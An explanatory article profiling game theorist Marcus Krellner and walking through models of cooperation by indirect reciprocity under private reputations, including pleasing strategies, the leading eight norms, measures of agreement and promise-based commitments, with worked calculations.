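# Marcus Krellner: from models of reputation to models of AI regulation

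## Career, and the problem of private reputations

Marcus Krellner is an evolutionary game theorist who builds mathematical models and computer simulations of cooperation. Most of his own work concerns reputation. People who help others earn a good name and get help in return, and Krellner studies whether this can still work when people disagree about who deserves one. Since 2024 he has also worked with many co-authors on models of AI regulation in which the players are users, AI developers and regulators.

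### The public record

The public record of his career consists mostly of papers. An online computer science bibliography has ten entries under *Marcus Krellner* between 2020 and 2026, two of them versions of the same article. The earliest is a July 2020 conference paper with The Anh Han. Han works at Teesside University in north-east England and had earlier modelled agreements in which two parties promise to cooperate and set the compensation for a breach in advance. He was one of Krellner's doctoral supervisors and later the corresponding author of AI papers that the two wrote with larger groups.

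Krellner listed Teesside University as his affiliation in spring 2023, when he and Han posted the preprint *We both think you did wrong* (Krellner and Han, 2023). The university awarded him a doctorate on 16 February 2024 for his thesis, *Indirect Reciprocity with Private Assessments - Problems and Solutions* (2024), supervised by Yifeng Zeng, Han and Simon Lynch. A month later, *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024), which he wrote with ten co-authors, listed him at the School of Mathematics and Statistics of the University of St Andrews, in Scotland. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) listed him there again in March 2025. A revised version of *Words are not Wind*, first posted as a preprint (Krellner and Han, 2023), is dated February 2025 and lists both affiliations.

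One of Krellner's publications is unrelated to cooperation or AI. He was third author of *Evolution of phenotypic plasticity leads to tumor heterogeneity with implications for therapy* (Syga, Jain and colleagues, August 2024), which models brain tumours whose cells switch between migrating and dividing. Natural selection acts on the inherited rule for switching. As in his other models, simple rules compete in a population and the better ones spread.

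Public sources do not document Krellner's earlier degrees, his job title at St Andrews or his present post.

### How strategies spread

Classic game theory works out what rational players would do. Evolutionary game theory does not require players to be rational. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) traces the field to the work of John Maynard Smith. In an evolutionary model, each member of a population follows a strategy, meets others and earns a payoff, and strategies that earn more become more common. In biology this happens because successful organisms leave more offspring. In models of human behaviour it usually happens because people copy those who are doing better.

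Alalawi and colleagues use a standard formula for the copying. A randomly chosen player A looks at another player B and adopts B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are the two players' average payoffs and β, the strength of selection, sets how much the difference matters. Take β = 1. If B earns 2 units more than A, A copies B with a probability of about 88%. If the two earn the same, the probability is 50%, and if B earns 2 units less it falls to about 12%. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. Now and then a player also tries a random strategy without copying anyone, so that a strategy which has died out can return. Theorists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it.

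The simplest setting for this is the donation game. A donor chooses whether to give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, and the recipient makes no choice. Suppose b is 5, c is 1, and two people each get one turn as donor. If both help, each ends with 4. If both refuse, each ends with 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 5. This two-way version is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each person ends up 1 better off by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both refuse than if they both help.

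In a large population where half the members always help and half never do, everyone takes one turn in each role. Half of all donors are helpers, so everyone receives 2.5 on average. Helpers give up 1 and are left with 1.5, while refusers keep the full 2.5. With β = 1, a helper who looks at a refuser has a 73% chance of switching, and a refuser who looks at a helper has a 27% chance. The gap of 1 stays the same however many helpers remain. Imitation therefore moves the population towards a state in which nobody helps and everyone earns 0, whereas everyone would earn 4 if all helped.

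### Reputation as a way out

People who meet repeatedly can solve this problem by returning favours, which is called direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity covers the harder case of people who may never meet again. You help someone, others see or hear about it, and a third person later helps you because of it.

The same numbers show why this can work. People who help only those with a good reputation now replace the unconditional helpers, and we assume for the moment that everyone considers these conditional helpers good and the refusers bad. A conditional helper still receives 2.5 on average but incurs the cost only half the time, which leaves 2. A refuser receives nothing, so imitation now favours helping.

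This supposition has a difficulty, however, because conditional helpers refuse half the people they meet, and an observer may see them do it. How the observer judges a donor depends on the assessment rule. The best-known simple rule is image scoring, under which helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that image scoring is unstable because people are supposed to refuse those with a bad reputation but lose their own good reputation when they do.

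The remedy is justified defection, under which an observer condemns a refusal to help a good person but accepts a refusal to help a bad one. The observer has to consider the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. Krellner calls this principle justified punishment in the thesis.

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. They allowed an assessment to depend on the donor's action, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. Each of these has two possible values, which makes eight situations and 256 ways of judging them. A strategy also needs one of 16 action rules, which tell donors when to help, given their own reputation and the recipient's. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight did well, and these became known as the leading eight. Under all eight, helping a good person earns a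 good reputation and refusing to help a good person earns a bad one. They differ in how observers judge dealings with bad people. Under the rule known as Stern Judging, observers condemn anyone who helps a bad recipient, while under some of the others such help is acceptable.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, meaning that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. The theory for that case is now well developed. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out which rules are evolutionarily stable under public assessment even when people make errors, and recovered the leading eight.

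### Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora

Under private assessment, observers form their opinions independently and can disagree about the same person. A model of 100 people has to track 100 reputations if assessment is public, but 9,900 opinions if it is private and everyone has an opinion of everyone else. Private assessment can also cause a problem that cannot arise under public assessment.

Suppose four people all follow the principle of justified defection. Ben once refused to help a good person. Ann and Dora saw this correctly and think Ben is bad, but Carl misread it and thinks Ben is good. Ann now has the chance to help Ben and refuses. Dora considers the refusal justified and still thinks Ann is good. Carl thinks Ann refused to help a good person, so he judges her to be bad. Carl and Dora had disagreed only about Ben, but now they disagree about Ann too.

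If Carl next has the chance to help Ann, he will refuse because he thinks she is bad. Dora thinks Ann is good, so she will condemn Carl. All four hold the same moral standard, and the only mistake was Carl's misreading of one event involving Ben. That mistake has still damaged the reputations of Ann and Carl, who both acted as that standard required.

Under image scoring, Carl and Dora would have agreed about Ann, because both would have seen her refuse and condemned her. But image scoring also condemns people who refuse to help the selfish, which is the fault that justified defection was meant to repair. If observers take the recipient's reputation into account, a donor can safely refuse the selfish, but a disagreement about one person can then lead to a disagreement about the next. Krellner and Han note in *We both think you did wrong* that a single disagreement can cascade in this way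 until all opinions are bad or practically random, even if no one errs again.

### The leading eight under private assessment

In 2018, two years before Krellner's first paper on the subject, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues showed how much damage this does. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, they simulated the leading eight without assuming that everyone agrees. Most of the eight failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation.

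Schmid, the study's second author, gives the details in a chapter of her thesis. Each of the leading eight competed in a population of 50 against people who always help and people who never do. The benefit of helping was 5 and the cost 1. Observers had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction and a 5% chance of misreading what they saw. In four of the eight contests, including the one with Stern Judging, the population consisted mostly of refusers in the long run. In a fifth, a rule called Judging survived alongside the refusers, but nobody cooperated. Two more strategies persisted at moderate frequencies. Only Consistent Standing became the population's usual strategy. The researchers then varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of interactions that people observed. Even with the three more successful strategies, cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

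A second analysis isolated the process in the story of Ann and Ben. Everyone in a population uses the same one of the leading eight strategies, and everyone considers everyone else good, except that one player considers one other player bad. No further errors occur. Hilbe and colleagues proved that the population is certain to return to full agreement under only four of the eight strategies. Under Stern Judging and Judging, each such disagreement leads on average to one further refusal of help. When errors keep occurring, opinions under Stern Judging end up random, and under Judging everyone eventually considers everyone else bad. In the Institute of Science and Technology Austria's press release, *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), Josef Tkadlec, who did the mathematics of how disagreements spread, adds that with some strategies a single disagreement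 can split a population into two hostile camps.

Consistent Standing, the most successful of the eight, also has a weakness. With these error rates, when the benefit is more than about 1.5 times the cost, it resists people who never help, and when the benefit is less than about 5 times the cost, it resists people who always help. But between those two values, another strategy can invade. The invader differs only in that it doesn't allow justified defection, so its followers condemn a good person who refuses to help a bad one.

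These results depend partly on how often players experiment. In the contests, new strategies appeared very rarely, so the whole population nearly always shared one strategy. When players tried a random strategy 1% of the time, three of the leading eight did keep cooperation going for long stretches, in a stable mixture with players who always help. Indirect reciprocity is therefore still possible with private assessment, but without the guarantee that the leading eight seemed to offer.

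Forgiveness helps in direct reciprocity, but Schmid and colleagues found in 2021 that it made private reputations less accurate. They simulated a population of 90 in which a third followed one of the leading eight strategies, a third always helped and a third never did. With 5% errors, followers of the leading-eight strategy considered one another bad 11.6% of the time, more than double the error rate, because errors led to further disagreements. When these players overlooked an offence 5% of the time, recording a good opinion where the rule called for a bad one, the share of bad opinions rose to 12.5%. The share of never-helpers with a good reputation rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. People forgive independently of one another, so if Carl pardons an offender and Dora does not, they have one more thing to disagree about. Occasionally helping someone bad, without changing one's opinion of them, did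 slightly better and reduced the share of bad opinions to 10.9%. Schmid had more success with finer-grained reputations, where observers keep a running score for each person and count anyone above a threshold as good.

Krellner's thesis takes up the same problem and makes four contributions. The first is the finding that adding more rules, or more specific ones, brings no improvement on justified punishment. The second is pleasing, a strategy in which donors act on other people's opinions of the recipient instead of their own, and which can stabilise indirect reciprocity. The third is a system of joint commitment, which performs well under private assessment because observers judge people only if they had promised to cooperate. The fourth is a set of equations that predicts how the classic strategies and newer ones such as pleasing will behave. Krellner describes it as the first analytical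 model of disagreement under private assessment.

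## Pleasing: acting on other people's opinions

Ann refused to help Ben because she thought he was bad, and Carl condemned her because he thought Ben was good. Krellner and Han's first remedy, which they call pleasing, is for someone in Ann's position to find out what other people think of Ben before deciding whether to help him. They introduced it at an online conference in July 2020, in *Putting oneself in everybody's shoes*, and developed it in *Pleasing Enhances Indirect Reciprocity-Based Cooperation Under Private Assessment* (2022), an article in the journal *Artificial Life*. Part of Han's funding for the article came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on the risks of AI, although the article is about cooperation in general.

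### What a pleasing donor does

Pleasing donors do what others expect of them and set aside their own judgement of the recipient. In Krellner and Han's *We both think you did wrong*, the donor collects some other people's opinions of the recipient, then helps if most of them think the recipient is good and refuses if most think the recipient is bad.

The number of people consulted can vary and can be small. It is slightly less clear whether the donor's own opinion counts too. Krellner's thesis describes acting on other people's opinions "instead of our own", as do both papers on pleasing. The 2023 description contrasts pleasing with going "only" by one's own opinion, which would also fit a donor who counts that opinion as one vote among several. Including the donor's opinion hardly matters if the donor consults fifty people, but it could decide the outcome if the donor consults two.

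Pleasing is a way of acting, so people can combine it with different rules for judging others. Ann can help Ben while still thinking he is bad. Pleasing also protects donors from their own mistakes. Suppose Ann misread Ben's behaviour and everyone else saw it correctly. If she acts on her own opinion, she will treat Ben in a way that nobody else understands, and her reputation will suffer. She can avoid this by asking others what they think of Ben and acting on their opinion instead.

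### How much approval it wins

A small calculation shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose 60% of a large population think the recipient, Ben, is good and 40% think he is bad. Everyone sees the donor's action correctly. The observers follow Simple Standing, one of the leading eight, so they approve of all help but approve of a refusal only if they think the recipient is bad.

A donor who follows a private opinion is like a random member of this population. With probability 0.6 the donor thinks Ben is good and helps, and everyone approves. With probability 0.4 the donor refuses, and only the 40% who think Ben is bad approve. The expected share of observers who approve is

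0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

A pleasing donor who knows what the majority thinks always helps Ben, and everyone approves.

Under Stern Judging, observers also condemn help to someone they think is bad. Helping Ben now wins the approval of 60% of observers and refusing him wins the approval of 40%. A donor who follows a private opinion can expect

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

while the pleasing donor gets 0.60. Pleasing is still better, but 40% of the observers now think badly of the donor, so the disagreement about Ben has become a disagreement about the donor as well. Under Simple Standing the donor's help gives nobody a reason to object, and the disagreement stays with Ben.

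The same calculation for other recipients gives a more mixed picture.

| Share who think the recipient is good | Simple Standing, own opinion | Simple Standing, pleasing | Stern Judging, own opinion | Stern Judging, pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Under Stern Judging, pleasing wins more approval than acting on a private opinion, unless opinion is split exactly in half. Under Simple Standing, it wins less when most people think the recipient is bad. The pleasing donor then always refuses, which offends the minority, whereas a donor who follows a private opinion sometimes helps, which offends nobody. The loss is tiny when nearly everyone thinks the recipient is bad, and serious only when the recipient falls just short of a majority, like Ben with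 40% support. So following the majority's opinion of the recipient is different from seeking as much approval as possible. Under Simple Standing, a donor who wanted only approval would help everyone, and people who never help would thrive.

Pleasing also has a cost, because the donor helps more often when the majority thinks well of the recipient. Take the earlier values of 5 for the benefit and 1 for the cost, and suppose that the donor later has one chance to receive help from a random observer who acts on a private opinion. If 60% of people think Ben is good, the extra approval of 0.24 under Simple Standing is worth 1.2. The donor's probability of helping also rises by 0.4, which costs 0.4. The net gain is 0.8, before any cost of finding out what people think. Under Stern Judging, the extra approval is worth only 0.4, and the cost of the extra help cancels it. If 90% of people think Ben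 is good, the net gain is 0.35 under Simple Standing and 0.30 under Stern Judging.

So far the donor has known everyone's opinion. A donor who asks just one random person gains nothing in this calculation, because that person's opinion is no more likely to match the majority than the donor's own. Asking three people helps, and it helps more when more people already agree. If 60% think Ben is good, at least two of the three will say so 65% of the time, and approval under Simple Standing rises only from 0.76 to 0.79. If 90% think he is good, at least two will say so 97% of the time, and approval rises from 0.91 to about 0.97, nearly three quarters of the gain from asking everyone.

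### What Krellner and Han found

A strategy that wins approval for one decision may still fail in a population where reputations keep changing and other strategies compete with it. In *Putting oneself in everybody's shoes*, Krellner and Han found that pleasing significantly increased both the amount and the stability of cooperation. In the *Artificial Life* article, they concluded that most strategies can overcome the problem of private assessment if their followers please others. According to both abstracts, pleasing still works when donors consult only a few people and when it carries an extra cost. Neither abstract gives cooperation rates or the size of that cost.

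The journal article also made the outlook for the leading eight less bleak. Krellner and Han examined a wider range of conditions than earlier studies had, and found that some of the eight still function under private assessment, with cooperation well above what they call an objective baseline. This is compatible with the more discouraging results of Hilbe and colleagues, because a strategy can fall well short of full cooperation and still be well above the baseline. The case for pleasing strategies is that they did even better than these partly successful ones.

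In a three-page conference paper, *The Last One Standing?* (2022), Krellner and Han disputed the common argument that indirect reciprocity works only if reputations are public. They wrote that recent papers suggested otherwise, and that there were more ways to improve indirect reciprocity than people had considered.

### Whether the opinions are still private

One objection is that pleasing brings back some of the public information that private assessment was supposed to remove. If donors can find out what everyone thinks of Ben, they will all make the same decision about him. The majority opinion then largely replaces the public reputation used in the older models.

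Krellner and Han's results on small samples and extra costs are a partial answer, since a donor who asks a few people, at some cost, is still far from knowing everyone's opinion. Their later paper *We both think you did wrong* gives another. It argues that public and private assessment are not simply opposites, because agreement under private assessment can vary and need not be low. Pleasing fits within that range, because people who please others can still disagree about Ben and about one another. For example, if most people think Ben is bad and Ann refuses to help him, Carl will still condemn her.

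Pleasing makes people's behaviour more alike. If 90% of the population think Ben is good, two donors who follow their own opinions will treat him the same way 82% of the time. If each donor first asks three people and follows the majority, this rises to about 95%, although nobody has changed their mind about Ben.

This is a good answer to the charge that pleasing is public assessment under another name, but it is less convincing about where donors get their information. They have to learn other people's opinions before they act, and they need honest answers. Ben's friends have a reason to vouch for him whatever they think, and so does Ben if anyone asks him. An extra cost can represent the effort of asking around, but not the risk of being misled.

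Pooling opinions completely also does not restore all the benefits of public assessment. In *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, Mun, Le and Baek (2024) modelled people who repeatedly average their opinions with those of others. Opinions can take any value from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). Suppose four people rate Ben at 1, 0, 0 and 0. If they all give every opinion equal weight, they agree on 0.25 after one round. If each of them instead keeps half the weight on their own opinion and gives the other half to the group average, the first person moves to 0.625 and the others to 0.125. The gap between them halves in every round. In simulations with 50 people who used Simple Standing, disagreement died away faster when people averaged their opinions.

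Yet Mun and colleagues found that only four of the leading eight keep full cooperation stable against errors in this setting. Under these four, a good person can help a bad one and still be considered good. They include Simple Standing but not Stern Judging or Consistent Standing, even though Consistent Standing was the most successful of the eight in the contests of Hilbe and colleagues. When the simulations started from random opinions, followers of Consistent Standing ended up rating one another at about 0.65.

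The reason lies in what happens to people with middling reputations. In this model, a follower of Stern Judging rates a donor at

1 − y − z + 2yz

where y is how much the donor helped and z is the observer's opinion of the recipient. Suppose everyone rates everyone else at 0.9 and helps accordingly, so that y and z are both 0.9. The new rating is 0.82. In the next round it is about 0.70, and it goes on falling towards 0.5. Everybody agrees throughout, and cooperation declines anyway.

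The findings of Mun and colleagues show that a remedy can make people agree and still leave them cooperating poorly, and that the choice of assessment rule still matters. Averaging turns a dispute over whether Ben is good or bad into a shared view that he is somewhat good, which Stern Judging handles badly. Pleasing turns the same dispute into a decision either to help or to refuse, so those findings do not show that pleasing would fail with Stern Judging.

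### Other remedies

Pleasing has several alternatives, which differ mainly in what they require of people. Finer-grained reputations, which Schmid studied in her thesis and then with colleagues in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), require no communication. If Ben has refused help many times and Carl misreads one of those refusals, Carl's running score for Ben rises a little but stays below the threshold for a good reputation, so Carl and Dora still agree that Ben is bad. However, this method requires a longer memory, and it is less useful for judging near-strangers because Carl needs to have seen enough of Ben for one mistake not to matter.

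Opinion synchronisation aligns the opinions themselves, for instance through gossip. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, connected the models of public and private assessment by varying how closely people's opinions match. They found that cooperation is stable only if opinions are sufficiently synchronised. When people form opinions independently, cooperative norms are unstable or at best neutrally stable, meaning that a rare alternative can do equally well and gradually spread by drift. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that cooperation can rest on wholly independent judgement. Pleasing is consistent with this finding, because pleasing donors don't act independently even when their opinions are independent. Synchronisation also helps some rules more than others. Krellner and Han point out that it doesn't change average reputations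 under image scoring, because observers using that rule ignore their own opinion of the recipient.

In the newest proposal, people come to agree without exchanging opinions. In August, Kobe University (2026) announced a study by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In most models, observers who watch Ann refuse Ben revise only their opinion of Ann. In Tham and colleagues' model, they can also revise their opinion of Ben. Murase and Hilbe had already explored updating both reputations in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (2023).

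One version, which Tham and colleagues call recipient image scoring, worked particularly well. Observers consider anyone who receives help good and anyone who is refused help bad. When Ann refuses Ben, Carl therefore comes to think Ben is bad, as Dora already does. Carl and Dora may still disagree about Ann, but they will agree about the next person who refuses Ben. They learn Ann's opinion of Ben from her behaviour, so nobody needs to ask her.

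The researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to test more than a million combinations of norms, a much broader search than the comparisons of the leading eight. According to Kobe University, they found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and led to high cooperation, and all 61 required observers to update the recipient's reputation in some way. This suggests that how others treat a person may be an important source of agreement about them, and one that requires less of people than pleasing does.

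But recipient image scoring can spread mistakes as well as correct them. If Carl wrongly thinks Ben is good and helps him, everyone who sees it will think better of Ben. The opposite mistake is worse, because if one person treats Ben badly, everyone else may then do the same. Tham warns that this tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, but leaves the question of whether people really form reputations this way to future research.

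## Moral rules, agreement and promises

Pleasing changes how people act but doesn't specify how they should judge one another. Most researchers who studied private assessment had tested only a few assessment rules, usually ones that already worked under public assessment, where everyone shares the same opinions. They could therefore have missed rules that do badly under public assessment but well under private assessment.

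### A search through 258 strategies

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, therefore compared all the strategies in their framework with one another. As in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search, there are 256 ways of judging, but donors can consider only the recipient's reputation, not their own. That gives 1,024 combinations, but many behave identically, for example because they differ only in having the labels "good" and "bad" swapped. Removing the duplicates leaves 258 strategies. In 256 of these, people help or refuse according to reputation. In one of the other two they always help, and in the other they never do.

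To find out whether a strategy is stable, Perret and colleagues imagined an infinitely large population of "residents" who all follow it, and added a rare "mutant" with a different strategy. The mutant's advantage over the residents is

b × P(resident helps mutant) − c × P(mutant helps resident) − (b − c) × P(resident helps resident)

where P stands for probability. A mutant with a positive advantage spreads. A strategy that gives none of the 257 possible mutants a positive advantage counts as evolutionarily stable.

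With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, residents who always help one another earn 4. A mutant who never helps bears no cost and earns 5 times the probability of receiving help. The residents are therefore safe from this mutant if they help it less than 80% of the time.

When nobody made errors, 53 strategies were stable for at least some ratios of benefit to cost, whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start. In 38 of them, people helped one another rarely or never. The other 15 led to full cooperation, and they differed mainly in how observers treat someone who refuses to help a good person:

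| Who loses their good name by refusing a good person | Strategies | Help that a never-helper receives | Cooperation is stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any donor | 4 | None | b is greater than c |
| Only donors the observer considered good | 7 | About half the time | b is at least 2c |
| Only donors the observer already considered bad | 4 | About as often as opinions were good at the start | b is more than 2c if half were good, more than 10c if 90% were |

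Under all 15, a good person can help anyone, even someone bad, and stay good, while at least some refusals to help a good person earn a bad reputation. Observers also approve of enough other behaviour for opinions to improve until everyone thinks well of everyone else, even if people disagree at first. Simple Standing meets all these conditions. Stern Judging does not, because its followers condemn a good person who helps a bad one, and half of the leading eight fail for the same reason.

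Justified defection, a good person's refusal to help a bad one, turned out to matter less than its prominence in the theory suggests. Under one of the most robust strategies, people condemn such refusals but still reach full cooperation, because in the end nobody is considered bad. Perret and colleagues used this result to reinterpret a 2001 laboratory experiment. The experiment had seemed to show that people do not follow standing rules, since participants gave too little credit to those who had refused to help a refuser. Perret and colleagues think the experimenters should have measured how people treat someone who refuses to help a good person.

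### Why errors undo the result

Once people made errors, never helping was the only stable strategy left. A calculation based on the model of Murase and Hilbe shows what goes wrong. Suppose everyone follows Simple Standing, only one person observes each interaction, and observers record the opposite of the correct verdict 2% of the time. Let h be the share of opinions that are good. Apart from errors, an observer disapproves only if the donor thinks the recipient is bad and the observer thinks the recipient is good, which has a probability of h(1 − h). In the long run,

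h = 0.02 + 0.96 × (1 − h(1 − h))

which gives h = 0.875. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the residents earn 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. A mutant who always helps offends nobody, has a good reputation with 98% of the others and earns 0.98 × 5 − 1 = 3.9. This mutant spreads, and once unconditional helpers are common, people who never help can exploit them.

Changing the benefit does not make Simple Standing stable. If the benefit is more than about 1.19 times the cost, people who always help do better than the residents, and if it is less, people who never help do better. Murase and Hilbe found this instability whenever opinions are independent. Under any rule of this kind, either always helping or never helping does at least as well as following the rule, because Ann cannot infer Carl's opinion of Ben from her own. If she refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is bad, Carl is no more likely to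 approve than if she had tossed a coin.

The same calculation without errors gives h = 1, so residents and unconditional helpers both earn 4. Perret and colleagues count such a tie as successful resistance, which is reasonable in an infinite population. In a finite one, unconditional helpers could spread by chance, which would then allow people who never help to spread. The 15 cooperative strategies are therefore less secure than "stable" suggests, even without errors.

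However, a strategy can be common without being stable. When the benefit was 20 times the cost, one of the 15 strategies had a larger advantage over most mutants than the strategy of never helping did, even with errors. Perret and colleagues suggest that it could be more common than never helping if imitation is partly random, but they did not simulate this.

In 2022, Krellner and Han had taken a more hopeful view of private assessment in *The Last One Standing*. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) found strong support for this view in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. They examined 16 assessment rules in a large population where everyone observes every interaction but makes errors independently. Simple Standing was stable over a range of benefits that widened as errors became rarer. With 10% errors, it was stable when the benefit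 was 3 times the cost. Image scoring could invade when the benefit was at most 1.1 times the cost, and people who think well of everyone could invade when it was at least 20 times the cost.

Only two other rules were ever stable. One considers everyone bad. The other, Shunning, condemns anyone who deals with a bad person in any way, and was stable only within narrow limits. Stern Judging was never stable, because its followers' opinions again became random and they could not tell fellow followers from people who never help.

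Fujimoto and Ohtsuki considered fewer rules than Perret and colleagues, but the results probably differ mainly because of the number of observers. Perret and colleagues assumed that only a few people see each interaction, and checked their calculations with simulations that used a single observer. If everyone sees the same events, Ann's opinion of Ben is a clue to Carl's, so it makes sense for her to act on it.

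### Measuring agreement

Krellner and Han study agreement itself in *We both think you did wrong*. They describe a population by its average reputation r, which is the share of all opinions that are good, and its agreement a, which is the probability that two randomly chosen observers have the same opinion of a randomly chosen person.

Most earlier models tracked only r and assumed that people agree no more often than chance would produce:

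a = r² + (1 − r)²

If r is 0.6 and two observers judge independently, they both approve with a probability of 0.36 and both disapprove with a probability of 0.16, so a is 0.52. But r is also 0.6 if everyone likes the same 60% of people and dislikes the other 40%, and then a is 1.

To cover the cases in between, Krellner and Han treat the population as two groups, the lucky and the unlucky. The lucky make up a share r of the population and the unlucky make up the rest. If d is the difference between the two groups' reputations, the lucky must have a reputation of r + (1 − r)d and the unlucky r − rd, so that the average is still r. Solving for d gives

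d = √(1 − (1 − a) / (2r(1 − r)))

If r is 0.6 and a is 0.76, d is about 0.71. About 88% of observers then think well of a lucky person and about 18% of an unlucky one. When d is 0, everyone has the same reputation and agreement is at the level of chance. When d is 1, everyone agrees.

Krellner and Han then consider eight possible interactions, in which the donor and the recipient are each lucky or unlucky and the donor either helps or refuses. For each one, they calculate how likely it is and what share of observers will approve of the donor afterwards. This shows whether r and a will rise or fall on average, and the model's prediction is the point at which neither changes.

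The groups arise because people with the same strategy have different experiences. Under image scoring with 10% errors, a donor who happens to meet someone they like helps, and 90% of observers approve. A donor who meets someone they dislike refuses, and only 10% approve. These judgments create agreement only if many people see the same event. If each event has only one observer, Carl and Dora base their opinions of Ann on different events.

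Krellner and Han tested the model on 171 strategies. Observers could approve, disapprove or leave their opinion unchanged. In each simulation, all 100 people followed the same strategy. Misperceptions occurred between 0% and 40% of the time, and observers recorded the wrong verdict between 0.1% and 5% of the time.

When everyone observed every interaction, agreement exceeded chance by at least 0.05 in a quarter of the cases where people helped only those they considered good. Agreement fell as fewer people observed, and with a single observer it was practically at chance. Krellner and Han point out that results from single-observer models, including their own with Perret, may therefore not apply when more people observe.

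The predictions were very accurate. For observation rates of 25% or more, the median distance between the predicted and simulated values of r and a was 0.003, and at least 92.7% of predictions were within 0.01. With a single observer, only 72.3% were within 0.01. These figures exclude a few cases in which repeated simulations or calculations gave different results.

The older assumption often predicted average reputation well enough. At observation rates of 25% or more, the new model improved the prediction by more than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 4.6% to 11.5% of cases. But among strategies that help only good people, that share reached 24% when everyone observed, and the largest improvements were about 0.5.

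### When agreement helps

More agreement does not always mean more cooperation. Suppose donors help only those they consider good and nobody makes errors. A follower of Stern Judging approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient, so the average share of approving observers is a. Under Simple Standing, observers disapprove only if the donor refuses someone they consider good, which makes the share (1 + a)/2. Under image scoring they approve whenever the donor helps, so the share is simply r. With an average reputation of 0.6, this gives:

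| Agreement about recipients | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Stern Judging would benefit most from agreement but cannot create it, because observers who disagree about the recipient always disagree about the donor too. In Krellner and Han's simulations, agreement under this rule tended to fall to the level of chance.

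Agreement can do harm under a few rules. Under one known as GKGB, observers condemn a donor who refuses to help someone the observers consider bad. Donors refuse to help only people they themselves consider bad, so the more often observers share a donor's opinions, the more often they condemn that donor. Even where agreement increases cooperation, it leaves some people temporarily disliked by nearly everyone. Their luck evens out over time, but Krellner and Han note that this may be too late for someone who needs a minimum income to survive.

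Because everyone in a simulated population followed the same strategy, these results show how much people would cooperate under a given rule, but not whether the rule would survive competition. The model also cannot represent two of the leading eight, including Consistent Standing, because their followers consider what they previously thought of the donor. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's method describes more exactly how reputations vary from person to person, but only when everyone observes every interaction. Krellner and Han's approximation works for any observation rate, an advantage they emphasise in the version that the journal *Applied Mathematical Modelling* put online in March 2026.

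### Judging people by their promises

In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han tried to make agreement unnecessary. Two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Before they decide, each can offer to promise cooperation. The promise counts only if both offer it, and each then pays a small cost. Everyone else learns of this joint commitment and sees what the two do next. Keeping the promise earns a good reputation, and breaking it earns a bad one. Without a joint commitment, nobody judges either of them.

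Ann can now avoid Ben without risking her reputation. If she thinks he is bad, she makes no promise and does not cooperate. Carl may think Ben is good, but he has no reason to condemn Ann because she has not broken a promise. If she does make a promise, Carl only needs to see whether she keeps it, whatever he thinks of Ben. Observers can still misread what she does, but one person's mistake about Ben no longer leads to a disagreement about Ann.

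Krellner and Han combined three ways of deciding when to promise with three ways of deciding when to cooperate:

| Offers to promise | Never cooperates | Cooperates only after a joint promise | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Defector | Defector | Unconditional cooperator |
| Only to people considered good | Observant faker | Observant upholder | Observant cooperator |
| To everyone | Naive faker | Naive upholder | Naive cooperator |

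In an example where the benefit is 5.5, cooperating costs 1, promising costs another 1, and observers misread 1% of actions, people who keep their promises have a good reputation with 99% of the others, while fakers have one with 1%. Two naive upholders always make a promise and earn 3.5 each. Two observant upholders occasionally distrust each other by mistake and earn about 3.43 each. Being naive is therefore slightly better, as long as everyone is honest.

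The advantage reverses when upholders meet fakers. An observant faker earns about 4.46 on average against a naive upholder, who loses about 1.98. Against an observant upholder, the same faker manages to make a promise only about once in a hundred meetings and earns less than 0.05.

The strategies replace one another in a cycle. At these values, if one observant upholder joins 99 people who never cooperate, that strategy has a 97% chance of taking over the population, compared with 1% if people copied one another at random. A single naive upholder has a 3.5% chance of displacing the observant ones. If that happens, a single observant faker has an 87% chance of taking over from the naive upholders, and then observant upholders can return.

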